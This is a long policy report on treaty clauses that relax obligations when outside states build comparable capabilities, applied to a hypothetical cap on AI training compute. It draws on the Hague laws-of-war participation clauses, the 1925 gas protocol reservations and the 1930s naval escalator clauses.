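# AI agreements whose obligations lapse when states outside them build comparable systems

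## What these clauses are and why states ask for them

A treaty binds only the states that join it, which are called its parties. It does not stop other states, the non-parties, from doing what the parties have given up. Some treaties therefore make the parties' duties depend on what non-parties do, so that a limit loosens, ends or never starts because of a non-party's conduct. These terms have no standard name, so this report calls them non-party clauses. Governments have put them into treaties on the conduct of war, on warships and on nuclear weapons, and anyone drafting an agreement to limit advanced AI would have to decide whether to do the same.

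Suppose that states A and B agree to cap the size of the AI models that anyone on their territory may train. State C does not join. Two years later, C begins to build a model as strong as any that A and B allow. C has not broken the agreement, and nothing stops it from going further. Whether A and B must still keep to their cap depends on the terms of their agreement.

### What the parties would be limiting

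The cap would most likely apply to training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals for international AI agreements that had appeared since 2023, most of which regulate models above some level of training compute. They use compute partly because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and partly because it requires physical chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and which governments can detect and count. There is no agreed threshold, and those in the reviewed proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

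Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given date, so the level of ability it refers to changes over time. In the case of A, B and C, "as strong as theirs" describes what C's model can do. Training compute is only a rough guide to that, because better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given level of ability. Proposals therefore tend to provide for revising the threshold regularly, as Scholefield and colleagues note.

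C could also use models developed in A and B. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and a developer who publishes them (an "open-weights" release) lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter the model without repeating the training. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives it part of the stronger model's ability for much less compute. Either method might let C field a comparable system after a training run far below the cap. A clause triggered only by C's training compute would then not take effect, even though C had the kind of system the clause was meant to cover.

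### Four forms

A and B can refuse to start without C. A minimum participation threshold sets the number of states, or names the particular states, that must join before anyone's obligations begin. If C is on the list, A and B are never restrained while C is not. But C can then keep the whole treaty from starting by doing nothing, and A and B go on building in the meantime. The threshold also applies only until the treaty starts, so it gives no protection afterward against a fourth state that nobody thought worth listing.

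Alternatively, the cap can start at once and end automatically. The treaty names a trigger, meaning the event that loosens the duties, and when C's conduct meets it, the cap ends for both A and B without a vote or a waiting period. Older treaties on the laws of war had terms that worked like this. Somebody still has to make the finding, meaning decide that the trigger has occurred, even though the form seems to leave little to judgement. A and B may disagree about the strength of a model inside a data centre in C, whereas everyone can see a state enter a war. A may then believe that the cap has lapsed while B believes that it still holds, and B will regard A's next training run as a breach.

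A gentler design lets the limits rise in steps. A tells B that C is building and how far above the cap A intends to go, and B may then go equally far. The naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 had "escalator clauses" of this sort for warships. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and C is training a model with three times as much. A and B could then go to 3 × 10²⁵ and no further, and the treaty would stay in force, including their duties to report and to admit inspectors. But the parties cannot know in advance how high the cap will eventually go, because that depends on C.

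The last form is a right to leave. Under a supreme-interests clause, a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must announce this, and its duties continue until a notice period ends. B cannot overrule A's decision. A may withdraw because of C's model or anything else it considers grave enough, so this is the broadest of the four forms and the least informative about what the parties feared. Withdrawal can also be too slow. If the notice period is six months and A gives notice when C starts a four-month training run, A is still under the cap when C finishes. A's exit from a two-state treaty also releases B, but in a larger treaty the remaining parties keep their duties until they too decide to leave.

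A treaty can combine these approaches. Parties might require certain states to join at the start, allow limited steps upward afterwards, and keep withdrawal in case those steps are not enough.

### Cheating and danger are separate conditions

Two other kinds of condition look similar but work differently. One applies when a party cheats. If B secretly trains a model above the cap, the general law of treaties allows A to suspend its own duties in response to a serious breach. That threat gives B a reason to comply, but it doesn't apply to C, which owes A nothing. A is also likely to know much less about C. B has accepted inspections and reporting, whereas A has to work out what C is doing from satellite images, customs records, intelligence and whatever C chooses to publish.

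The other kind of condition depends on how dangerous a model is, whoever builds it. The clearest example is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose at the end of their review. Its central actors are AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States, Japan and several other countries. The scheme runs roughly as follows:

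- The institutes set a threshold of training compute, decide how to calculate it and revise it over time. They may add other measures.
- Developers above the threshold submit to tests during development, at intervals that the institutes approve. The institutes or other public bodies carry out some of these tests with access to the model's inner workings.
- Accredited private auditors may examine the developer's security and its management of risk.
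- If the institutes conclude that a model poses an unacceptable risk, through loss of human control, some other malfunction or malicious use, the states that are parties must make sure that its development pauses.

The treaty is conditional in the sense that the pause begins only after a finding of risk. Under a non-party clause, restraint ends after a finding about an outsider's strength, which may have little to do with whether the parties' own models are safe.

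Both conditions could hold at once if the institutes found A's next model too dangerous and A paused while C carried on with a similar one. Scholefield and colleagues recommend no provision for this situation. They do say the treaty would need the United States and China as parties to be effective. This resembles a participation threshold, but they present it as a requirement for success and do not make the start of anyone's duties depend on it.

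A finding about C's model would also usually be less reliable, because the testers would lack full access unless C had published the weights. Even with full access, testing is an immature science, and Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's own view that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

### Why governments want the clause, and why others resist it

States ask for these clauses mainly because they fear being overtaken while bound by a promise not to compete. For a party to the treaty, it is bad if every state builds these systems and better if none does, but the worst outcome may be that it holds back while a state outside the treaty builds them. An unconditional cap exposes the party to that outcome for as long as the treaty lasts. A non-party clause shortens the exposure, which makes states more willing to make the promise.

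American officials already reason this way about China, though no treaty is in place. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that believes this will either refuse to sign a cap that a rival outside the treaty can ignore or sign only with a way out.

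The objection to these clauses is that one outside state can end the restraint of every party. Suppose A and B are parties and C is not. If C starts building a comparable system, A's cap lifts, A's new model alarms B, and soon A and B are racing each other because of a system that C may never finish. C need not intend this. A rumour might be enough if the treaty lets each party decide for itself whether C is close, because the party keenest to build has the most to gain from deciding that it is. The clause also gives C some leverage, since C can threaten to trigger it.

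The weight of these arguments depends a good deal on what the cap is for. If A and B mainly want to avoid falling behind in power, matching C restores their position, and the case for a clause is fairly strong. But if they adopted the cap because models above it might escape human control, a second such model in A adds another source of the same danger without removing the one in C.

The exception would be a model that lets A defend itself against C's, as Bessent's argument assumes. That assumption is weakly supported. In a post introducing Scholefield and Barten's paper, their organisation, the Existential Risk Observatory, wrote that many AI safety research projects seem to count on defence having the advantage over attack, but that researchers have so far done little to determine whether it does or what such a defence would look like.

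The effect of a non-party clause also depends on catch-up time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the capability at which the leader has stopped. If that time is long, the clause could go unused for years and barely weaken the treaty, but a short catch-up time might bring it into play soon after the cap takes effect. In the same remarks, Bessent described China's effort to build its own chips as "probably many years behind". He has export controls to defend, however, and his estimate concerns chips. Open weights and distillation could make the catch-up time for models much shorter.

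Opponents of the clause also face a problem, because a state that believes it is losing may withdraw or cheat even if the clause is left out. A modest, orderly loosening of its obligations might have kept it in the agreement. Some proposals for AI agreements would instead put pressure on the outside state, for example by restricting trade with it.

### Where diplomacy stood in early December 2026

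These clauses require a limit that could lapse, and the United States and China have not announced one. Scholefield and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It is a framework convention, a type of treaty that generally sets broad duties and leaves the details to later protocols. A numerical cap on training, and any clause for loosening it, would fit more naturally in a protocol than in the convention itself.

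The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a bilateral line of communication for AI incidents when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange by November, while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and promised the next exchange in November. Neither quoted passage mentions a limit on training or on anything else developers might build. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation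 and competition* (2026).

The same article reports that Bessent described the dialogue in somewhat more detail in a speech on November 10. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Chinese ministries objected.

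Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump, speaking at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that the details of the incident channel were still unsettled that day.

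According to the American account, the Shenzhen talks produced an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human involved in the decision. Bessent announced it on television the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. Bessent added that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding. If so, it is the opposite of a non-party clause, because it is supposed to hold whoever is ahead. It is also easy to keep, since it leaves both states free to build whatever they like.

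The American argument treats China as state C, the outsider whose progress makes restraint look unwise, but the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would need China as state B, one of its parties. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on December 14 and 15. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on the German investor site aktiencheck.de, lists AI regulation among the subjects, along with trade and Taiwan, relying on a South China Morning Post report of December 1.

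## Rules of war that lapse when a non-party joins the fighting

The oldest kind of lapse clause takes effect automatically. Under a general participation clause, or *si omnes* ("if all") clause, a rule that two states have both accepted stops applying between them when a state that never accepted it is also fighting in their war. Governments put such a clause into the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 and then into most of the war treaties they concluded at the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907.

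### Two wordings

In 1868 an international military commission met in St Petersburg to consider a Russian proposal to ban certain projectiles. The resulting *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* banned any projectile below 400 grammes that was explosive or carried inflammable material, but only in wars among the parties. The ban would "cease to be compulsory from the moment when" an outside state joined either side in such a war.

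The first Hague conference reused this design in three declarations in July 1899. Each declaration "shall cease to be binding from the time when" a non-party joins one side of a war between parties. *Declaration (IV,1)* prohibited, for five years, launching projectiles and explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* banned the use of projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas, and *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* banned the use of bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body.

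The second conference used different wording in its *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), usually known as the Fourth Hague Convention. The convention required parties to instruct their armies in line with annexed Regulations on matters such as prisoners, sieges and occupied territory. Under Article 2, the Regulations apply only between parties, and "then only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention".

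Suppose that A and B, both parties, go to war in the spring, and that C, a non-party, joins B in the autumn. Under both the 1899 and 1907 wordings, the rules apply until the autumn and then stop. If C is fighting from the first day, the 1907 rules never apply. Whether the 1899 rules apply is arguable, because C has not joined a war that parties were already fighting. If C later makes peace while A and B fight on, all the remaining belligerents are parties, so the 1907 rules would presumably resume, but the 1899 declarations contain no wording about resumption.

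A party that wanted to leave the gas declaration or the 1907 convention had to give a year's notice, and its exit released nobody else, whereas C's entry into the war released every party immediately. No text named a person or body to announce the release.

### The reason for the clause, and how far it reaches

The clause is usually explained as preventing a military disadvantage. Suppose A and B are parties to the gas declaration, and A is fighting both B and B's ally C, which is not a party. Without the clause, A could answer C's gas with its own but could not use gas against B's troops, even if they held the next stretch of the same trench. B would meanwhile benefit from C's gas attacks without breaking any promise. The clause prevents this by ending the promise between A and B.

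The lapse is broader than the problem requires. C's arrival frees B from its obligations too, although B has gained an ally and suffered no disadvantage. It also happens whether or not C uses the forbidden weapon, or even owns it.

The explanation is weaker still for much of what the 1907 Regulations covered. A can feed prisoners from B's army however C treats its own captives, and lose little on the battlefield by doing so. The case for the clause is therefore reasonably good for a ban on a weapon that would help whoever used it against a mixed force, but poor for rules that protect people already out of the fight. The drafters of 1907 nevertheless made all the Regulations depend on the same condition.

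### The First World War

A state that signs a treaty usually becomes a party only once its government ratifies it, meaning formally accepts it. The Dutch government's official table of parties to the *Convention respecting the laws and customs of war on land* (1907) gives a signature date but no ratification for Bulgaria, Greece, Italy and the Ottoman Empire (entered as Türkiye), all of which fought in the First World War. Serbia and Montenegro also signed in 1907 but are missing from the table, and lawyers have generally treated them as never having ratified.

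Serbia, a non-party, was a belligerent from the first day, so the most important code of land warfare did not, by its own terms, apply to the largest war its parties had yet fought. Without Serbia and Montenegro, the code would have applied for about three months, until the Ottoman Empire entered the war.

States could fall back on the 1899 version of the same convention. Article 4 of the 1907 text replaced it between states that ratified the new one, and otherwise left it "in force as between the Powers which signed it" but did not ratify the replacement. Britain and Germany had ratified both. Read strictly, the 1907 convention had replaced the 1899 one between them and then failed to apply because of Serbia, which left them with neither. One could argue that a convention that doesn't apply can't replace another, but Article 4 does not settle the point.

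Even if the older code did revive, it had its own participation clause, worded like those in the 1899 declarations. The Dutch table for the 1899 *Convention with respect to the laws and customs of war on land* shows ratifications by Bulgaria, Greece, Italy and the Ottoman Empire. It also lists a 1901 ratification under Yugoslavia, which did not exist until 1918, so this is probably Serbia's. Montenegro appears only as a successor state from 2006, so the table doesn't show whether it was bound in 1914.

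Liberia, which has no row in the table, had never joined the 1899 code when it declared war on Germany in August 1917. Its forces made no difference to the fighting in Europe. If the code had still been in force, Liberia's declaration would have ended it for Germany, Britain, France and everyone else. Liberia had already accepted the newer and fuller code by acceding to the 1907 convention in February 1914.

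The gas declaration was probably still in force under its participation clause when German troops released chlorine near Ypres in April 1915. The declaration covered only projectiles, so releasing the gas from cylinders arguably complied with its wording. Both sides were soon firing gas shells. The United States had refused to sign in 1899, so its entry into the war in April 1917 formally ended the declaration, about two years after the restraint had collapsed in practice. The participation clause played no part in that collapse, which resulted from a narrow definition and Germany's willingness to exploit it.

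The Dutch table for the balloon declaration (the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*) lists it as ending for its parties on 4 September 1905, five years after the first ratifications. The 1907 conference renewed it with the same participation clause, but France, Germany and Russia did not join. All three were in the First World War from its first week, so the renewed ban could not apply to it.

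Armies in 1914 still believed they had rules to follow. Governments on both sides kept accusing each other of violating the Hague Regulations. The drafters had also put a general safeguard in the preamble to the 1907 convention, which said that in cases the Regulations did not cover, civilians and soldiers would remain under the principles of the law of nations. They wrote it for gaps in the Regulations, and it was less clear whether it also helped when the participation clause made the whole convention lapse. But it suggests that they did not think of the treaty as the only source of restraint.

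### German ships in British courts

The clause came up in disputes over merchant ships before prize courts, the national courts that decide whether a government may keep a ship or cargo it has seized in wartime. Before 1907, no rule of international law stopped a state from confiscating the enemy merchant ships it found in its harbours when war broke out, according to a note on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, *Hague Convention (VI) on Enemy Merchant Ships* (1907). Since the Crimean War, however, some countries had by custom given such ships a reasonable time to leave.

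The Sixth Hague Convention turned part of that custom into a duty. A state could hold an enemy merchant ship that was in its port when war broke out, but could not confiscate it. The convention had the same participation clause as the one on land warfare, and mostly the same states had not joined it. The Dutch table for the *Convention relative to the legal position of enemy merchant ships* (1907) again lists Bulgaria, Greece, Italy and the Ottoman Empire as having signed without ratifying, and it has no row for Serbia or the United States.

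On its plain words, therefore, the convention gave a German shipowner no claim in a British court. Yet the courts heard such claims from early in the war. *The Möwe* (1914), from ICLR, which publishes the main series of English law reports, describes a November 1914 ruling by Sir Samuel Evans, president of the court. He had to decide whether the owner of an enemy merchant ship had a right to appear, and whether a ship captured "at sea" could benefit from a convention about ships in port. He ruled that enemy owners could appear if they claimed protection under a Hague convention.

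The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, which heard appeals in prize cases, went further in February 1922. United Press Association's *Prize Ships*, a cable printed in New Zealand, reported that it overturned the condemnation of three small German merchant ships. The British authorities had seized them in London and Liverpool at the outbreak of war, and the Admiralty had then requisitioned them. The judges held that the owners were entitled to the benefit of the Hague convention, so Britain could detain the ships but not confiscate them. They ruled this way even though Lord Sumner, who delivered the judgment, allowed that Germany might have "flagrantly disregarded her obligations" under the convention.

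The ships were almost certainly the Blonde, the Prosper and the Hercules. *Danziger Rederei Aktien Gesellschaft (Owners) v. The Procurator-General* (1922), in Lloyd's Law Reports, lists all three in its heading. Lord Sumner presided, and the questions for decision included the effect of the Sixth Hague Convention.

So a British court gave German owners the benefit of a treaty that, on its wording, had never applied in the war because Serbia was not a party. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one country's court, which ruled more than three years after the fighting stopped, when generosity over a few small steamers carried no military risk. But it does show that a treaty written to lapse automatically may not do so once somebody has to apply it to a particular case. The owners waited more than seven years to learn whether they could rely on it.

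Britain later left the convention in the ordinary way, by giving notice on 14 November 1925, and was free of it a year later. France did the same in July 1939. Both governments could have waited for a non-party to enter their next war and so release them, but they evidently preferred to choose the date.

### How governments dropped the clause

In 1929 governments adopted two new Geneva Conventions, one on the wounded and sick and one on prisoners of war. Both reversed the old rule. If one belligerent was not a party, the convention still bound the belligerents that were parties to one another.

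During the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States were parties to the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, but the Soviet Union was not. A clause like the one in the 1907 convention would have ended Germany's treaty duties towards its British prisoners, and Britain's towards its German ones, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Under the 1929 convention those duties continued, and the great majority of British and American prisoners in German hands survived.

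Soviet prisoners had no such protection from the treaty, and some three million of them died in German custody. The Soviet Union's failure to ratify was hardly the main cause, since the German leadership was waging a war of extermination in the east and had other excuses. But German orders relied on that failure. In September 1941, Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, objected that the general principles of international law protected prisoners even where the convention did not. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel dismissed the objection as a relic of chivalrous warfare.

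The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 dealt with this gap in Article 2, which is common to all four. Parties stay bound towards each other even if a non-party is fighting. They are also bound towards the non-party if it accepts and applies the convention's rules. Under the 1899 design, a non-party's entry into the fighting could only reduce the parties' duties.

The old clause came up again at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried the surviving German leaders in 1945 and 1946. The defence argued that the 1907 convention did not apply because several belligerents had never become parties. This was a sound reading of Article 2, since Italy, Bulgaria and Greece had still not ratified. The tribunal declined to decide the point and held that by 1939 all civilised nations recognised the Regulations as a statement of the laws and customs of war. Customary law arises when states generally follow a practice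 and regard it as legally required. It binds them whether or not they have signed a treaty, so a condition in the convention could not remove it.

In support, the judges cited the convention's preamble, in which the parties said their purpose was "to revise the general laws and customs of war". The judges gave little other evidence for the date of 1939, and their own governments had just defeated the defendants. Later courts and governments have nonetheless accepted the conclusion.

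Customary law is not much help to anyone drafting a limit on a new technology. By 1939, the rules on prisoners and occupied towns had decades of military manuals and shared expectations behind them. A numerical cap on training compute would have no comparable history, so if a non-party clause ended the cap, there would probably be no customary rule still limiting the parties.

### The narrower form for poison gas

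Conditional promises survived longer in the law on gas. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits using poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war. It has no general participation clause, and it binds its parties towards one another. But France, Britain, the Soviet Union and a number of other states attached reservations, which are statements limiting what a state accepts. Under a typical reservation, the state owed the duty only to other parties, and the duty would cease towards any enemy whose armed forces or allies failed to respect the ban.

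This differs from the 1899 gas declaration in two ways. First, the use of gas releases a party from its obligation, so a non-party that joins the war with only conventional weapons does not affect it. Second, the release applies only towards states on the side that used gas. If B's ally C uses gas, A is free towards B but still bound towards every other party whose side has refrained.

The Second World War shows the legal effect of this difference. Neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the protocol. Under the 1899 wording, the ban between Britain and Germany would have ended by December 1941, when the United States and Japan entered the wider war, but under the protocol it continued. A British lawyer might still have argued that Japan's use of gas in China released Britain from the ban towards Germany, Japan's ally. Britain did not act on such an argument, and neither side used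 gas on the battlefields of Europe. Fear of retaliation probably did more than the protocol to prevent its use, though the reservations were in effect a public statement of the same threat.

The threat was credible because the protocol banned using gas but not possessing it. Parties could make gas, store it and train with it, so a state released from its promise could respond within days. A state that had kept to a cap on training, however, would have no stronger model in storage and would still have the whole training run to do when it was released.

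Many states, including France and Britain, have since withdrawn their reservations. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the possession and use of chemical weapons under any circumstances, including retaliation, and does not permit reservations to its articles.

### What an automatic trigger still leaves to judgement

Entry into a war is public enough that the automatic form should need no finding, but the First World War only partly supports this. Everyone knew that Serbia was fighting. It was harder to say whether a convention had stopped applying between Britain and Germany because Serbia was not a party to it, or which version of the land-war code then remained in force. Some entries in the list of parties are still doubtful a century later. An AI agreement would raise all of these legal questions, in addition to the difficulty of judging C's model from outside.

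The more serious defect is that the lapse bears no relation to the outsider's importance. Liberia in 1917 counted for as much as the United States. The equivalent today might be a small non-party that hosts one foreign company's data centre. If the parties' cap ended whenever any non-party exceeded it, a single training run there could release the United States and China from their promises to each other, and a party tired of the cap might quietly encourage the project. A drafter could reduce this risk by naming the outside states that count or by requiring that the outside system pose a real military or economic threat. Either change would make the clause less automatic, and the second would again require someone to decide whether the condition had been met.

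Governments dealt with this problem in 1929, and in a different way in the gas reservations, by separating the parties' relations with each other from their relations with the outsider. That works because conduct in war is directed at a particular state. If A and B are parties and C is not, A can withhold gas from B and use it against C, or treat B's prisoners under the convention whatever it does with C's. But A can't train a larger model than the cap allows in response to C and still keep to the cap with B, because B has to reckon with the model once it exists. The makers of naval treaties had the same difficulty, since a battleship that a party builds in answer to an outsider also threatens the other parties. In the 1930s they tried letting the limits rise in proportion instead of ending them.

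## Naval limits that rise when a non-party builds bigger ships

The first treaty limits on warships could not rise without every party's consent. In the Washington treaty of 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy limited their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and fixed how many each could keep. A party that believed a change of circumstances had affected its security could ask for a conference, but Article XXI, in the text held by Papers Past, New Zealand's digital archive, provided for amendment only "by mutual agreement".

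The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. These limits were in Part III, which bound only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but were not parties to Part III because they could not settle their own rivalry. According to a 1936 New Zealand Herald editorial, *COMPETITIVE NAVAL POLICIES*, the three remaining states added Article 21 as an afterthought, mainly because a French and Italian building race in the Mediterranean would endanger Britain.

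Article 21, soon known as the escalator clause, worked in this order:

- A party could invoke it if, in its own opinion, new construction by a state outside Part III had materially affected its security needs.
- It had to notify the other two parties, stating how much more tonnage it required in each category of ship, and why.
- It could then make the increase. There was no waiting period and no upper bound, and nobody could overrule it.
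- The other two could make "a proportionate increase" in the same category, whether or not the outsider threatened them. They also had to consult each other promptly.

### From the Mediterranean to the Pacific in 1936

Part III set totals that each navy could not exceed on 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired. The argument in 1936 was therefore about which old ships each navy had to scrap by then. Lord Stanley, for the Admiralty, told Parliament in May that Britain's destroyer limit of 150,000 tons would leave it with 117 ships, 43 of them over twelve years old. He added that another 40,000 tons would save 37 more, all also over twelve years old (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 May 1936 vol 312 cc1375-6*).

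Britain gave notice on 15 July that it would invoke Article 21 for those 40,000 tons. By the New Zealand Herald's count, states outside Part III had laid down or planned more than 70 submarines in Europe, and destroyers were the main defence against submarines. Time blamed the German navy that Hitler was building in defiance of the Versailles treaty, but Article 21 was meant for either kind of buildup.

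Britain had raised its destroyer limit by 27 per cent, which entitled each of the other two parties to raise theirs by the same percentage. Both responded within weeks.

| Party | Destroyer limit in the treaty (tons) | 27 per cent of that limit | Extra tonnage claimed by September 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 150,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 of destroyers |
| United States | 150,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 of destroyers |
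| Japan | 105,500 | about 28,100 | 11,059 of destroyers and 15,598 of submarines |

The United States told Britain that it was following "very reluctantly". Japan, according to the Horowhenua Chronicle's *OLD NAVAL VESSELS* (1936), said it did not have enough over-age destroyers to fill its share and would make up most of the difference with submarines. Japan offered no legal argument for this and had little basis for one, because Article 21 allowed a proportionate increase only in the category that the first party had specified, and Britain had specified destroyers. According to the Southland Times' *JAPAN'S NAVAL PLANS* (1936), US Navy Secretary Claude Swanson said that the submarine plan would violate the treaty.

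The British were calmer. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*, Bingham reported that Robert Craigie, a Foreign Office official, did not find the practical consequences very alarming, although Craigie could not see how Japan had reached its figures. However, Britain could not make an equivalent reply by keeping surplus submarines, because it had no surplus. Its under-age submarines came to 44,769 tons, according to Papers Past's *JAPANESE NAVY*, which was already below the treaty limit of 52,700.

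The Americans suggested that Japan invoke Article 21 on its own account, which would change the procedure but not the submarines. On 17 December the Japanese embassy said it was ready to do so because of the needs of national defence "in the present international situation". *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records the American reply that Washington did not question Japan's right to be "the sole judge in determining whether its security has been affected", provided that Japan used Article 21.

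This left little of the trigger, because Article 21 required new construction by an outside state and the embassy had named none. American officials did not ask it to name any, though newspapers had expected Japan to mention Soviet submarines in the Pacific. On the same day in London, Sir Samuel Hoare, the minister responsible for the navy, announced that Britain would use Article 21 again to keep five old cruisers. He too named no foreign ships, and cited only the worsening of "the general international situation", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 17 December 1936 vol 318 cc2632-4* (1936).

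Britain softened this second invocation by promising to keep the ships for at most five years of peacetime service and to rearm them with lighter guns as anti-aircraft ships, according to Papers Past's *BRITAIN TO RETAIN FIVE CRUISERS*. Japan replied by keeping one old cruiser, the 3,120-ton Tsushima, as Ambassador Saito informed Washington in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. The Japanese embassy also referred to a British decision to invoke the article over the conversion of four larger Hawkins-class cruisers. On 28 December, three days before the treaty expired, Britain and Japan formally notified the Americans about the five cruisers and the submarines, the Press' *BRITISH AND JAPANESE NAVAL POLICY* (1936) reports.

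European submarines led Britain to keep destroyers, which entitled the United States to keep as many, and Japan ended up with more submarines in the Pacific. By September the three parties had claimed about 107,000 extra tons in response to a threat that only Britain had cited. The proportional rule kept any party from falling behind another in destroyers, but it also let all three parties' limits rise at the pace of the party with the most dangerous neighbours. An AI agreement with the same rule would let every party raise its cap on training compute whenever the party most threatened by outside states raised its own.

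The clause does not explain all of this. The New Zealand Herald's editorial traced the trouble from the Mediterranean to the Pacific, but suspected that the real causes were Japan's plans on the Asian mainland and its antagonism with the United States. The timing gives that view some support. Papers Past's *LONDON NAVAL TREATY* reports that the Japanese press was suggesting extra submarine tonnage as compensation in May, before Britain had formally invoked the clause. The ships were also old. When a member of Parliament asked Hoare whether keeping the cruisers would affect the other parties' building programmes, he said that it might raise questions of scrapping but certainly not of building.

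### Two triggers in the 1936 treaty

Negotiators were already replacing this system. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would terminate the Washington treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, said his government wanted to end "the ratio system", under which Japan had a smaller battle fleet than Britain or the United States. Japan walked out of a new conference in London in January 1936.

The United States, Britain and France signed the resulting treaty on 25 March 1936. It limited the size and guns of each ship but not total tonnage. Every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue limits on total tonnage, according to a statement to the US Senate's foreign relations committee reproduced by ibiblio. The parties also promised to exchange their building programmes every year and to give details of each ship at least four months before laying its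 keel. The treaty was to run until the end of 1942, according to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

Two of the treaty's terms depended on states outside it, and they worked differently. Article 4 limited the guns of new capital ships to 14 inches, but if any party to the 1922 treaty failed to agree to this by 1 April 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches. The change required no judgment because the article specified the states, the date and the new limit. It was as automatic as the lapse clauses in the laws of war, except that it moved the parties to a higher limit and kept them there.

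Article 25 applied when a non-party authorised, built or acquired a vessel outside the treaty's limits on size or guns. Each party could then depart from those limits "if, and to the extent to which" it considered this necessary for its security. It had to tell the others exactly what it proposed and why, and the parties would consult to try to keep the departures to a minimum. Three months after the first notice, unless the parties had agreed otherwise, every party was free to depart from the limits until the treaty expired. A party still had to send the others the details of each new ship before laying its keel.

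This design was more careful than Article 21 of the 1930 treaty. Its trigger was a physical fact about a ship, while Article 21 required only a party's opinion about its own needs. It also imposed a delay and a duty to bargain, and the parties would keep exchanging information whatever happened to the limits. Article 26, a weaker term for other changes of circumstances, let a party alter its building programme for the current year but did not release it from the limits on size and guns.

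Article 6 set a separate rule for cruisers. A party could build them up to 10,000 tons instead of 8,000 if it thought that cruiser building by "any Power", including another party, had materially affected its security. The other parties immediately gained the same right. Parties did not have to wait three months, but the new ceiling was fixed in advance.

### Japan declines, then refuses to answer

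British diplomats tried to save the 14-inch limit in the winter of 1936–37. US Secretary of State Cordell Hull described their plan in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. The British ambassador would tell Japan that the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and several smaller naval powers had agreed to 14 inches, with an exception for two Soviet ships. He would ask Japan not to be the only power opposing the limit, and to do nothing that would make other powers invoke the escalator clause and so "bring the whole Treaty system to the ground".

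Japan declined on 27 March 1937, as Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden confirmed in Hansard's *HC Deb 07 April 1937 vol 322 cc169-70* (1937), so the limit was 16 inches for everyone when the treaty came into force that July. Six major naval powers had been prepared to accept a lower limit, though some of them may not have minded the change much. Nine months before Japan gave its answer, a question to ministers in Hansard's *HC Deb 08 July 1936 vol 314 cc1172-3* (1936) referred to a statement by the acting US Navy Secretary that the United States intended to change its policy and fit 16-inch guns because Japan had not joined.

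According to Time, reports then reached London, Paris and Washington that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships. On 5 February 1938 the three governments asked Tokyo for its building plans, and on 12 February Tokyo refused to reveal them (both dates are from a list of court exhibits on the Japanese site cultural.jp). As a non-party, Japan had no legal duty to reply, but its refusal looks a little odd given its earlier complaint about the treaty. Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, relayed press reports that the Navy Minister objected to joining because the treaty did not make signatories disclose their entire national defence plans.

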